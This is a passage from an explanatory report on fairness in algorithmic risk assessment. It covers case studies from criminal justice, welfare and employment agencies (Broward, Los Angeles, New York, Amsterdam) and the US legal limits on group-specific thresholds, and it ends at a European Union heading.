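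Among people who were not rearrested, all four types of model were more likely to predict rearrest for Black people, by 4.2 to 8.8 percentage points. Among people who were rearrested, three of the four were more likely to predict no rearrest for white people, by 1.8 to 2.9 points. Among people predicted not to be rearrested, however, white people were more likely to avoid rearrest. Joshi interprets this violation of predictive parity as bias against white people, because they had to be lower risk to get the same prediction. The result of a significance test therefore depends on which definition of fairness is tested.

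Joshi's significance levels are not reliable. He reports 250,000 records, about ten times the Institute's figure. For one model, a gap of 5.4 points has a test statistic of 64, which implies a standard error of less than 0.1 point. With about 26,000 people, the standard error should be between 0.6 and 1 point, depending on the follow-up period. The 250 models also shared almost all their training data, so the test cannot measure how much the gap would have changed if the developer had trained on different people.

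With the larger standard error, gaps of 4 to 9 points would still be clear, but the 0.1-point difference that Joshi also calls significant would not. The main gap runs in the same direction as those found by Mohler and Porter in Georgia, where Black people had the higher false positive rate, and by ProPublica in Broward County. The gap in Georgia was much smaller than the 21 points in Broward, though the models, labels and populations were all different.

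### Giving one group the other's records

*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) describes a method that changes the data about people before the model scores them. The aim is to treat Black defendants as if they were white. The data were a random sample of 300,000 people who appeared before a magistrate soon after arrest in a large American city and were then released. The label was whether a person was arrested for a violent crime within 21 months.

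They first trained a model on white defendants alone. It used 21 of about 70 available features, mostly prior arrests for serious crimes and current charges. They left out race, postcode, employment, marital status, juvenile records and minor offences because officials and others had raised concerns about bias. They counted a missed violent arrest as eight times worse than a false alarm. With this weighting, the model predicted a violent arrest for 28 per cent of white defendants, although only 7.5 per cent had one.

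The same model predicted that 41 per cent of Black defendants would be arrested for violence, but 11 per cent were. Its training data included no Black defendants, so the difference came from the features. Black defendants were younger on average, had more prior arrests for violence and had first faced adult charges at a younger age.

Berk and colleagues then used optimal transport, a technique that turns one distribution into another while changing each record as little as possible. With a single feature, it simply matches ranks. A Black defendant with more prior arrests than 90 per cent of Black defendants would get the number that 90 per cent of white defendants fall below. With many features, the computer chooses a weight Γᵢⱼ for each pair of a Black defendant i and a white defendant j to make

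Σ Γᵢⱼ × (distance between i and j)²

as small as possible. The weights for each Black defendant must add up to the same amount, and so must the weights for each white defendant. Each Black defendant then receives the weighted average of the matched white defendants' features. In an invented example, an 18-year-old with three robbery arrests, first arrested at 14, might get the features of a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest, first arrested at 16.

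The calculation ran out of memory at 5,000 records, so Berk and colleagues used 4,000. They trained another model to approximate the transported features for new defendants.

The result was evaluated with conformal prediction sets. Each defendant gets a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one at least 95 per cent of the time. If the evidence is weak, the set contains both outcomes, and the prediction is inconclusive.

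| Prediction set | White defendants | Black defendants, transported | Black defendants, approximated for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Violent arrest | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Either | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The method achieved almost exact demographic parity. Berk and colleagues make no claim about error rates because they do not trust the labels. If police treat Black people differently after release, arrest records cannot show what would have happened to a Black defendant if police had treated that person as white. Berk and colleagues prove that inferring this from the available data requires untestable assumptions, including that no unmeasured factor affects both a person's record and the chance of arrest.

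An appendix to the paper does report matching error rates. Among people with no violent arrest, the model wrongly predicted one for 28 per cent of Black defendants and 26 per cent of white defendants. Among those with a violent arrest, it missed 45 per cent of Black defendants and 44 per cent of white defendants. However, the paper transported the outcomes along with the features, which lowered the recorded rate of violent arrest among Black defendants from 11 to 7.5 per cent. The result shows that two distributions made nearly identical produce nearly identical error rates, but it is no evidence that the method would be equally accurate about what Black and white defendants really do.

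The method avoids levelling down, since forecasts for white defendants are the same as they would be if the city had no Black defendants. Berk and colleagues call this a potential Pareto improvement at the level of racial groups, meaning a change that helps one group and harms none. That description leaves out potential victims. If part of the difference in arrests reflects real differences in violence, the adjusted forecasts will be too low for some defendants, and releasing them could lead to more violent crime. Berk and colleagues do not estimate the size of any increase.

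The equality also depends on what magistrates do with the uncertain cases. If they detained only people clearly predicted to be arrested for a violent offence, they would detain 3 per cent of defendants of each race. If they also detained everyone in the "either" category, they would detain 42 per cent of white defendants and 46 per cent of Black defendants.

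## Use by public agencies

When an agency uses a tool, officials decide how many people they can serve, where to set the cutoff and whether to act on a flag. In Los Angeles, officials also helped choose which error rate to equalize.

### A list of 150 people in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare its social service plans in advance because staff seldom have time after a booking to research someone's history before the case is over. The plans would replace ordinary sentencing, and staff could prepare them for perhaps 150 people at a time.

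Rodolfa and colleagues built the model from nearly 2.5 million cases dating from 1995 to 2017. The office's records had no shared ID number for each person, so the team matched names, birth dates, addresses and licence numbers, which gave about 1.5 million people. The model scored only those with more than one earlier case or jail booking, a group of 415,614 at the start of 2017. Over the next six months, 4.4 per cent of this group (18,374) had a new case or booking, compared with 73 per cent (109) of the 150 people the model ranked highest. The team also made a forecast for the second half of 2017 before it had the records for that period, and 104 of the 150 people ranked highest had a new case or booking.

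With such a short list, most error rates are useless for comparing groups. Even a perfect list of 150 would include only 0.8 per cent of the 18,374 people who returned. The false negative rate is therefore above 99 per cent in every group, and the share of unlisted people who return is almost exactly the group's base rate. Differences in recall are still visible. The original list included 0.66 per cent of the white people who returned, or about one in 150. If it had included one in 300 from another group, the false negative rates would be 99.3 and 99.7 per cent, which look alike even though the second group would have half the first group's chance of a plan.

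To equalize recall, the team set a separate cutoff for each racial or ethnic group:

1. Take a past period with known outcomes and rank each group's members by score.
2. Go down each ranking and note, at every person, what share of the group's returners the list has reached so far.
3. Merge the rankings in order of that share and take the first 150 people.
4. Count how many came from each group, and give each group that many places on the next list.

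Apart from ties, this gives only one solution for a list of a given length, with no coin tosses. The office also has 150 places to fill, so it cannot equalize the rates by flagging nobody, as winners of the Georgia contest did.

The team offered officials four alternatives to the original list.

| Option | People on the list | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Equal recall, same size | 150 | The same recall in every group |
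| Proportional recall, same size | 150 | Higher recall in groups with higher base rates |
| Equal recall, longer list | 218 | About 0.81% in every group |
| Proportional recall, longer list | 228 | 0.66% for white, 0.80% for Hispanic and 1.04% for Black people |

The longer lists keep all of the original 150 people and add others from under-represented groups, which gives staff about 50 per cent more work. The same-size lists replace some of the original people with others. Both same-size options lowered precision, the share of listed people who returned, from 72.7 per cent (109 people) to 70.7 per cent (106 people).

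The proportional options were meant to help narrow the differences in how often each group returns, but the programme was too small to narrow them much. Even if every plan worked, reaching 1.04 per cent of Black returners and 0.66 per cent of white ones would reduce the ratio between the two base rates by less than 0.5 per cent. The stronger argument for these options is that they avoid a side effect of equal recall, which would have given Black people fewer places than the unadjusted list did.

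The team seems to have chosen the cutoffs using the same six months of data that it used to measure precision. If so, recall was bound to come out nearly equal across groups, and the figures do not show whether it would stay equal on the next list.

In January 2020, the office was implementing the system internally and exploring how to use it in everyday work. Rodolfa and colleagues treated the choice among the options as a policy decision for officials. Their results cover only predictions and do not show whether the plans helped anyone.

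The office could at least keep checking recall once the programme was running. A plan takes effect only after someone has returned, so it cannot affect whether they return, and the records show who returned among both listed and unlisted people. In a job training scheme, by contrast, nobody can tell which successful participants would have found work anyway.

### The same method in four other programmes

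Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested group-specific cutoffs on four more lists. Three came from work with government agencies. The fourth involved no agency and used public data from DonorsChoose, an American charity that helps teachers raise money for their classrooms.

| Programme | Predicted outcome | List | Base rate | Groups compared | Change in precision |
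|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 people | 12% | Race | At most 1 point (p = 0.84) |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 500 properties | 43% | Neighbourhood income | At most 1 point (p = 0.47) |
| School support, El Salvador | Pupil does not return next year | 10,000 pupils | 25% | Pupils old for their grade, and others | At most 1 point (p = 0.71) |
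| Help for teachers' appeals, DonorsChoose | Appeal not fully funded in four months | 1,000 appeals | 24% | School poverty | At most 1 point (p = 0.83) |

This was a harder test than the one in Los Angeles, because the researchers chose the cutoffs using one period and applied them to a later one. Without an adjustment, the gaps in recall were large, ranging from 50 per cent higher recall for white people in Johnson County to a disparity of as much as 250 per cent in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced the gaps and changed precision by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme, which is at most 5 people on a list of 500, or 100 pupils in El Salvador.

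None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but each programme had only five to ten test periods, so a significance test could easily miss a small loss. The size of the changes is therefore better evidence than the p-values.

In Johnson County, the models chosen without an adjustment had 40 to 100 per cent higher recall for white people than for Black people. With the adjustment, the ratio was close to 1 in later periods. Results for Hispanic people, about 11 per cent of the population, varied more. The researchers also tried picking the best model for each group separately, but this worked less well for Hispanic people because there were so few of them in the data that a model could, by chance, look better than it was. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20 per cent, this approach worked as well as the adjustment.

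Rodolfa and colleagues trained a model with Zafar and colleagues' constraint on false negative rates and selected the 500 highest scores, but recall was no more equal across groups than with an unconstrained model. The constraint applies at the threshold used in training, and the 500th-highest score can be far above that threshold. An agency with a fixed number of places should therefore adjust the list directly.

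The San Jose model remained accurate in a four-month field trial in 2017, and a field evaluation was under way in Johnson County when the study came out. The comparison of adjusted and unadjusted lists used past records, so it does not show how the people on those lists fared.

### Why a short list may cost less to equalize than detention

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists help because the cutoff is so high. People just below it are nearly as likely to need help as people just above it, so swapping some of them does little harm.

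Suppose two groups each have 5,000 people who will return, and a list of 150 people includes 100 from the first group and 50 from the second. If 70 per cent of those listed in each group return, recall is 1.4 per cent in the first group and 0.7 per cent in the second. Moving 25 places from the first group to the second makes recall roughly equal. If the people removed had a 68 per cent chance of returning and those added have a 64 per cent chance, the list loses only one person who will return.

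In Broward County, equalizing false positive rates replaced a similar share of detainees, 42 out of every 300. But the court was choosing 300 people out of 1,000, while Los Angeles was choosing 150 out of more than 400,000, so the court would probably have had to go much further down the risk scale to find replacements.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. When Rodolfa and colleagues varied the length of the Johnson County list, precision was almost the same with and without the adjustment at every length they tried. If equalizing longer lists reduces precision more, the effect did not appear within that range. They also expect a larger loss of precision where a model is much less accurate for one group than another, since the agency must then list more people from that group to find the same share of those in need.

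The consequences of a mistake differ too. The adjustment in Los Angeles wasted three more plans, while the estimated result in Broward County was a 7 per cent increase in violent crime by released defendants. The four-programme study is good evidence that agencies with few places to allocate can equalize recall with little loss, but it did not test detention or any rule that equalizes false positive rates.

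### New York's supervised release tool

New York City's supervised release programme let some defendants await trial outside jail without paying bail. The Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit, built a tool for the city to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a felony before the case ended. Defendants whom the tool rated "high" risk could not join the programme, whereas Los Angeles wanted to help the people most likely to return.

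In *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, Lum and Shah (2019) evaluated the tool using the data the agency had used to build it. The data covered 92,004 people arrested in the first half of 2009, including 47,370 whom judges released before trial.

| Measure | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking someone with a new felony arrest above someone without one | 64% | 68% | 66% |
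| False positive rate, counting "high" as a flag | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| False positive rate, counting "medium-high" and "high" | 11% | 17% | 22% |

The first measure was similar across groups, but the tool failed the others. Among people with no new felony arrest, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be ineligible. The tool also failed demographic parity, since 11 per cent of all Black defendants were rated "high", compared with about 5 per cent of white defendants.

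The tool also lacked predictive parity. In every risk category except the lowest, white defendants had fewer new felony arrests than Black and Hispanic defendants with the same rating. Lum and Shah note that someone could call this bias against white people, or defend it as a correction for excessive policing of the other groups. Equalizing false positive rates would widen the gap in arrests between Black and white defendants with a "high" rating. The city would have to raise the cutoff for Black defendants, and those still rated "high" would then pose an even greater risk than white defendants with that rating.

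Either remedy is uncertain because the label is based on arrests. The arrests date from the peak years of stop, question and frisk, which a court later found that police had applied in a racially discriminatory way. About 30 per cent of the felony arrests in the data were for drugs and 9 per cent for weapons, both common results of such stops. Manhattan had 4.5 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.3 per 1,000 white residents. Lum and Shah could not tell how much of the difference came from policing and how much from behaviour.

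The developers had tried to allow for selective labels, but did so incorrectly. Their model included two estimated probabilities, one for release and one for the case continuing, that together were supposed to give each person's chance of appearing in the data. For some people the two added up to about 2, though a probability cannot exceed 1.

A more basic problem is that the tool measured defendants' risk, not how much they would benefit from supervision. Lum and Shah point out that nobody had shown that high-risk defendants would benefit less than others. If they would benefit more, the programme was excluding the people for whom it could prevent the most arrests, and equalising false positive rates would not fix that.

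### Between the score and the decision

In mid-2019, New York changed its definition of "high" risk, which made many more people eligible. Moving a cutoff can greatly change the gap between groups even if every score stays the same. In the table, the gap between Black and white false positive rates is 4 points with the stricter definition of a flag and 11 with the broader one. Lum and Shah's results apply to the cutoffs from before the change, so the city would need a new audit to measure the gap afterwards.

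People charged with a violent felony were ineligible for the programme whatever their score. This rule excluded 12.7 per cent of Black defendants, 10.6 per cent of Hispanic defendants and 7.3 per cent of white defendants, so equal error rates in the tool would not have given the groups equal access.

Places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, decide for themselves which scores lead to supervision or other conditions of release, according to Bao and colleagues. Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically, but most places leave the final decision to a judge. Judges seem to override recommendations to detain more often than recommendations to release, according to research that Bao and colleagues cite. Researchers do not yet know whether this difference, or the higher rate of overrides for Black defendants, makes detention more or less equal.

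The frequency of overrides cannot settle this, as a hypothetical example shows. A tool flags 20 per cent of the people who would not reoffend in each of two groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Judges then override it in one of two ways.

| What judges do | First group detained | Second group detained |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 20% | 20% |
| Release 10% of flagged people in the first group and 30% in the second | 18% | 14% |
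| Detain 5% of unflagged people in the first group and 10% in the second | 24% | 28% |

In the last two rows, judges override the tool more often for the second group, but this helps that group in one row and harms it in the other. To know whether parity survives the overrides, a court has to record them separately for each group and each recommendation. The racial gap that Arnold and colleagues found in New York judges' own release decisions gives some reason to expect overrides to be uneven.

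Staff can also influence the result before any ranking exists. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Staff there choose search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns candidates, and staff pick a shortlist for the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Overall, results for women and men were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's chance of being shortlisted was 79 per cent of men's. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the process, although this age group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force.

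These figures compare selection rates, so they measure demographic parity. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, and the agency did not systematically record what happened after a shortlist went to an employer. An auditor therefore could not calculate how often qualified people missed out, which a test of equal opportunity requires. The agency could not see how TalentClue ranked people, and staff kept no record of their reasons, so it is also hard to tell whether the software or the staff caused a gap. An audit's result also depends on its date, since the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

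### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam measured bias in a model called Smart Check, corrected the bias, and measured it again on live cases. The model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of cases with errors.

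Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether the application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was partly a matter of opinion.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run tests on its confidential records. These are the results for the original model.

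| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged people | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalize the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Equal opportunity would equalize the third row, the false positive rate. The two are linked by

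false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

The table implies base rates of 47 per cent for Dutch nationals and 60 per cent for others. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15 per cent in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 28 and 37 per cent. The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, and its measure does that for each group as a whole. But a group with a higher base rate has a smaller proportion of blameless applicants, so each of them faces a greater risk of wrongful investigation.

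The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The caseworkers whom the model was supposed to replace were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

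The city reweighted its training data to correct the model. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the remaining applications. This weakens the link between nationality and the label, so a model trained on the data is less likely to score the groups differently. But reweighting does not limit false positives, so only a new test could show whether it had worked.

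In that test, the two groups had almost the same false positive rate. But the gap between them grew in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, as expected from the conflict between the criteria. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and that gap also grew.

The city then ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the original model.

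The gaps may partly reflect chance. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the women and 9 per cent of the men, the 2-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If both rates were higher, the same ratio between them would be stronger evidence of a real difference. In its own evaluation, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive, according to a project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam.

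The accounts also differ on whether the model worked. In the city's evaluation, it seemed to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse suggests that the cutoff was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher cutoff could have reduced flags but would not necessarily have removed the new gaps between groups.

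According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether a flagged case deserves investigation, a second investigates, and a third makes the decision. This gives applicants some protection from a mistaken flag. But it also makes the measured error rates depend on which cases staff considered worth investigating, and the city had already found their earlier choices uneven.

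Some critics had opposed the project from the start. A council representing welfare recipients called for an end to it in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model for nationality would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

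The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Caseworkers went back to choosing which applications to investigate, although the city's analysis had found their choices biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

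## Whether a public body may use group-specific thresholds

Suppose a court detains Black defendants with a risk of at least 50 per cent and white defendants with a risk of at least 40 per cent, so that false positive rates are equal. The court would then jail a white defendant with a 45 per cent risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk. Post-processing a yes-or-no flag can have a similar effect, because it can flag people at random with a probability that depends on their group. If the groups are races, anyone who loses out can argue that the state treated them worse because of their race. The court's wish to reduce a disparity doesn't defeat that argument, because American law gives the right to equal treatment to each person.

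### Treatment and impact

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice, such as a test that everyone takes, harms one group more than another without adequate justification. A risk score that ignores race but has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants may have a disparate impact. Setting a separate threshold for each race to correct the difference in error rates is disparate treatment.

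The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection covers only intentional discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had failed a verbal test more often than white applicants, and the Supreme Court held that this alone did not make the test unconstitutional. A state may therefore use a race-blind tool with unequal error rates unless someone proves a discriminatory purpose, but it needs a special justification to remove the gap by the simplest method, which is to set a different threshold for each racial group.

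Congress has gone further than the Constitution in some areas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, prohibits disparate treatment and also prohibits some practices for their disparate impact. The two prohibitions conflicted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) discusses at length. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself unlawful disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

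In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to prohibit employers from adjusting scores on hiring tests, or using different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A city that post-processed its hiring scores by race or sex would very probably break this law, even if doing so removed a large gap between groups.

### Strict scrutiny of a racial threshold

Outside employment, the justification a government needs for group-specific thresholds depends on how it defines the groups. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three levels of scrutiny that courts apply.

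| Trait | Level of scrutiny | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Race, national origin | Strict | The least restrictive means to a compelling interest |
| Sex | Intermediate | A substantial relation to an important interest |
| Age, disability | Rational basis | A rational connection to a legitimate interest |

Income classifications also get only rational-basis review, so San Jose could adjust its housing inspections by neighbourhood income, as Rodolfa and colleagues did on paper, with little constitutional risk. Adjusting them by race would face strict scrutiny, which government policies rarely survive. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about voting districts, the Supreme Court said it had recognized only two compelling interests for using race: preventing imminent and serious danger to people in prisons, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the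 law.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina and struck down both programmes. The Court objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure. Equalized odds is less open to this objection, because anyone with the data can calculate the gap in error rates between groups. The Court's other objections are harder to answer. It found the universities' racial categories crude, and those in the COMPAS files are crude too. It held that race may not count against anyone, which is a problem for any adjustment that levels down. It also faulted the programmes for lacking a logical end point, and an agency would have to keep adjusting its thresholds for as long as base rates differed.

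The most promising defence of a racial threshold is that it remedies past discrimination. New York City, for instance, could argue that a racial adjustment corrects for the discriminatory police stops behind some of the arrests in its supervised release data. But the city would have to fit the adjustment to the harm, and Lum and Shah could not tell how much of the difference in arrests came from policing. Equalized odds doesn't isolate that share either, because it removes the whole gap in error rates, including any part that would exist if the police had treated everyone alike.

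The Los Angeles list looks especially vulnerable to a legal challenge. Its method gives each racial or ethnic group a fixed number of the 150 places, which a court could easily regard as a quota. Officials could not defend the list by showing that it is accurate. They would have to show a compelling interest, and the Supreme Court has not recognized equal recall across the population as one.

### *State v. Loomis* and the use of gender

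The best-known court decision on COMPAS concerned the use of gender but did not involve a fairness adjustment. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report with high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he could not examine the company's secret formula, that the score described groups instead of him, and that it took account of gender. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court rejected the appeal. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score did not decide the sentence. It also required reports to include written warnings, one of which is that studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

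The court held that including gender made the scores more accurate, which it thought benefited defendants as well as the justice system. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender could overstate the risk that women pose. But Loomis had claimed a violation of due process, the right to fair legal procedures, and not of equal protection, so the court did not have to apply intermediate scrutiny.

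Accuracy might not have been enough under that test. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. It relied on figures showing that police had arrested 2 per cent of young men and 0.18 per cent of young women for drunk driving. The US Supreme Court found the connection between sex and drunk driving too weak to justify treating all young men differently. *Loomis* also offers little help to an agency that wants equal error rates for men and women, because equalizing them usually makes predictions less accurate.

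### Which criteria have a footing in legal sources

Nguyen and colleagues searched the Constitution, court decisions, statutes and regulations for three kinds of fairness. Procedural fairness here means leaving a trait out of the model, group fairness means parity on a measure such as error rates, and individual fairness means giving similar people similar results. They found a constitutional basis for all three, but found only procedural and group fairness in specific statutes and regulations.

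The legal basis for group fairness seems limited. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Washington v. Davis*, where the US Supreme Court held that disproportionate impact is relevant but doesn't by itself prove unconstitutional discrimination. Their most detailed example is a Californian statute that requires reporting on the risk levels and predictive accuracy of pretrial risk assessment tools by race and gender, but doesn't require anyone to close any gaps between groups. An Illinois statute goes further and bars the state's tool from discriminating by race, gender, education, socioeconomic status or neighbourhood, but it doesn't define discrimination as unequal error rates.

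States also disagree about which traits a tool may use. Nguyen and colleagues found general agreement that tools should not use race, but the regulations they examined differ on sex and age. Pennsylvania's and California's count both as risk factors, while those from Illinois and Oregon include neither. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that auditors could use the levels of scrutiny to decide which criteria to apply to which traits, but acknowledge that nobody has fully tested this framework.

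Defendants have found it hard to challenge risk scores. In a 2019 Michigan case, *People v. Younglove*, the defendants lost because they had no evidence that the judges had given their COMPAS scores any weight. Companies also keep their formulas secret. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal court in New York let an expert examine the data behind COMPAS, but only under strict confidentiality. A racial threshold would be much easier to challenge, because the agency's own code would show that race changed the decision. An agency that corrects a disparity with such a threshold may therefore face more legal risk than one that ignores the disparity.

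### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). It makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It also directs agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules a low priority, and the Attorney General to start repealing those under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act.

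Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, including many courts and police forces. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination and that private citizens cannot sue under the agencies' disparate-impact rules. Federal agencies could still enforce those rules, but they have begun to repeal them, and the Department of Justice (2025) ended its own effective 10 December 2025. The change may matter less in practice than it appears to, because the department described its enforcement since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". It had opened or conducted just over 100 Title VI investigations and reviews of all kinds in five years, and had made about 21,600 awards in four years.

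Other departments followed in 2026. The Department of Commerce (2026) issued its rule on 16 April. The Department of Transportation's rule (2026) took effect on 11 June, and the Department of Labor's on 2 July (National Law Review, *Title VI Shift*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services announced its rule on 23 July, and the Department of Education (2026) published one on 24 July. A tracker by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program also lists the Interior and Agriculture departments, as well as a proposal to remove disparate impact from federal housing rules, which the housing department (HUD, 2026) published on 14 January. In September, a judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain Title VI disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana entities (Dickerson, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate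 impact regulations*, 2026).

These changes remove one reason for a public body to look for a less unequal tool, but they don't stop it from measuring the gap. The Department of Justice left in place a rule that funding recipients should have racial data available, and both it and HHS still accept statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Attorney General recommended in July 2025 guidance that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Pillsbury considers this recommendation in tension with the repeal.

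Employment law has changed less, because disparate impact is part of Title VII itself. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring were unconstitutional. Its opinion would let an employer defend a test by showing that it is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Anyone challenging the test would have to identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A model with smaller gaps between groups and the same accuracy could be such an alternative, but only if it did not use different cutoffs by race. As the National Law Review points out, the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, and some states have recently strengthened their disparate-impact laws.

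### Using race to design a tool

There is a serious argument that a government can use race to build or choose a tool without using it to decide anyone's case. Once the tool is in use, everyone faces the same formula and threshold, and changing the race in a defendant's file would not change the result. On this view, officials who compare error rates across racial groups before adopting a tool are aware of race but do not classify anyone by it. Hellman, who defended error rates as a warning sign, also argues that American law permits more use of race within an algorithm than people often assume.

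Some court decisions support the distinction. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's mistake was to act after people had taken the exam and could expect promotion. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Court accepted that authorities may pursue racial goals by neutral means. In 2023, a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold a Virginia high school's new admissions policy, which did not consider individual applicants' race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

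The Office of Legal Counsel disagrees, arguing that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if officials take it to alter the racial balance, because it harms members of the group whose share they reduce. It quotes *Callais* as requiring strict scrutiny if race "played a role" in a government decision, and cites Justice Alito's dissent from the decision not to hear the Virginia case. Neither the office's opinion nor the dissent binds courts, though the opinion guides federal agencies. The test for voting districts has also been narrower than the *Callais* quotation suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* explains that strict scrutiny applies when race is the "predominant factor" in a map's design.

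The Supreme Court has not decided whether a fairness constraint in a prediction tool is constitutional. The table gives a rough assessment of how each method would fare if courts accepted the distinction between design and decision.

| Method | Where race enters | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring error rates on past cases | Audit | Yes |
| Replacing a biased label or dropping a misleading feature | Audit, if at all | Very probably, since better prediction is a reason unrelated to race |
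| Choosing the less unequal of two equally accurate models | Choice of model | Probably |
| Constrained training with race left out of the inputs | Training | Possibly |
| Separate thresholds, random flags or reserved places | Each decision | No |
| Correcting or transporting the features of Black defendants | Each decision | No |

Constrained training is the hardest case. The strongest point in its favour is that the finished model never receives anyone's race. But the developer explicitly trains it to keep a racial gap below ε, and the model may do so through features that act as proxies for race. Opponents could call this a disguised racial threshold. Supporters could reply that the aim is to make mistakes equally common across races, not to give any race a larger share of releases. That reply is reasonable, but after 2023 an agency could not count on a court accepting it.

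The methods that fail include some of the most effective in tests by Cruz and Hardt and by Rodolfa and colleagues. An American public body that wants to narrow racial gaps would be safer starting with the label, the features and the choice of model, even if this doesn't close the gaps completely.

### The European Union

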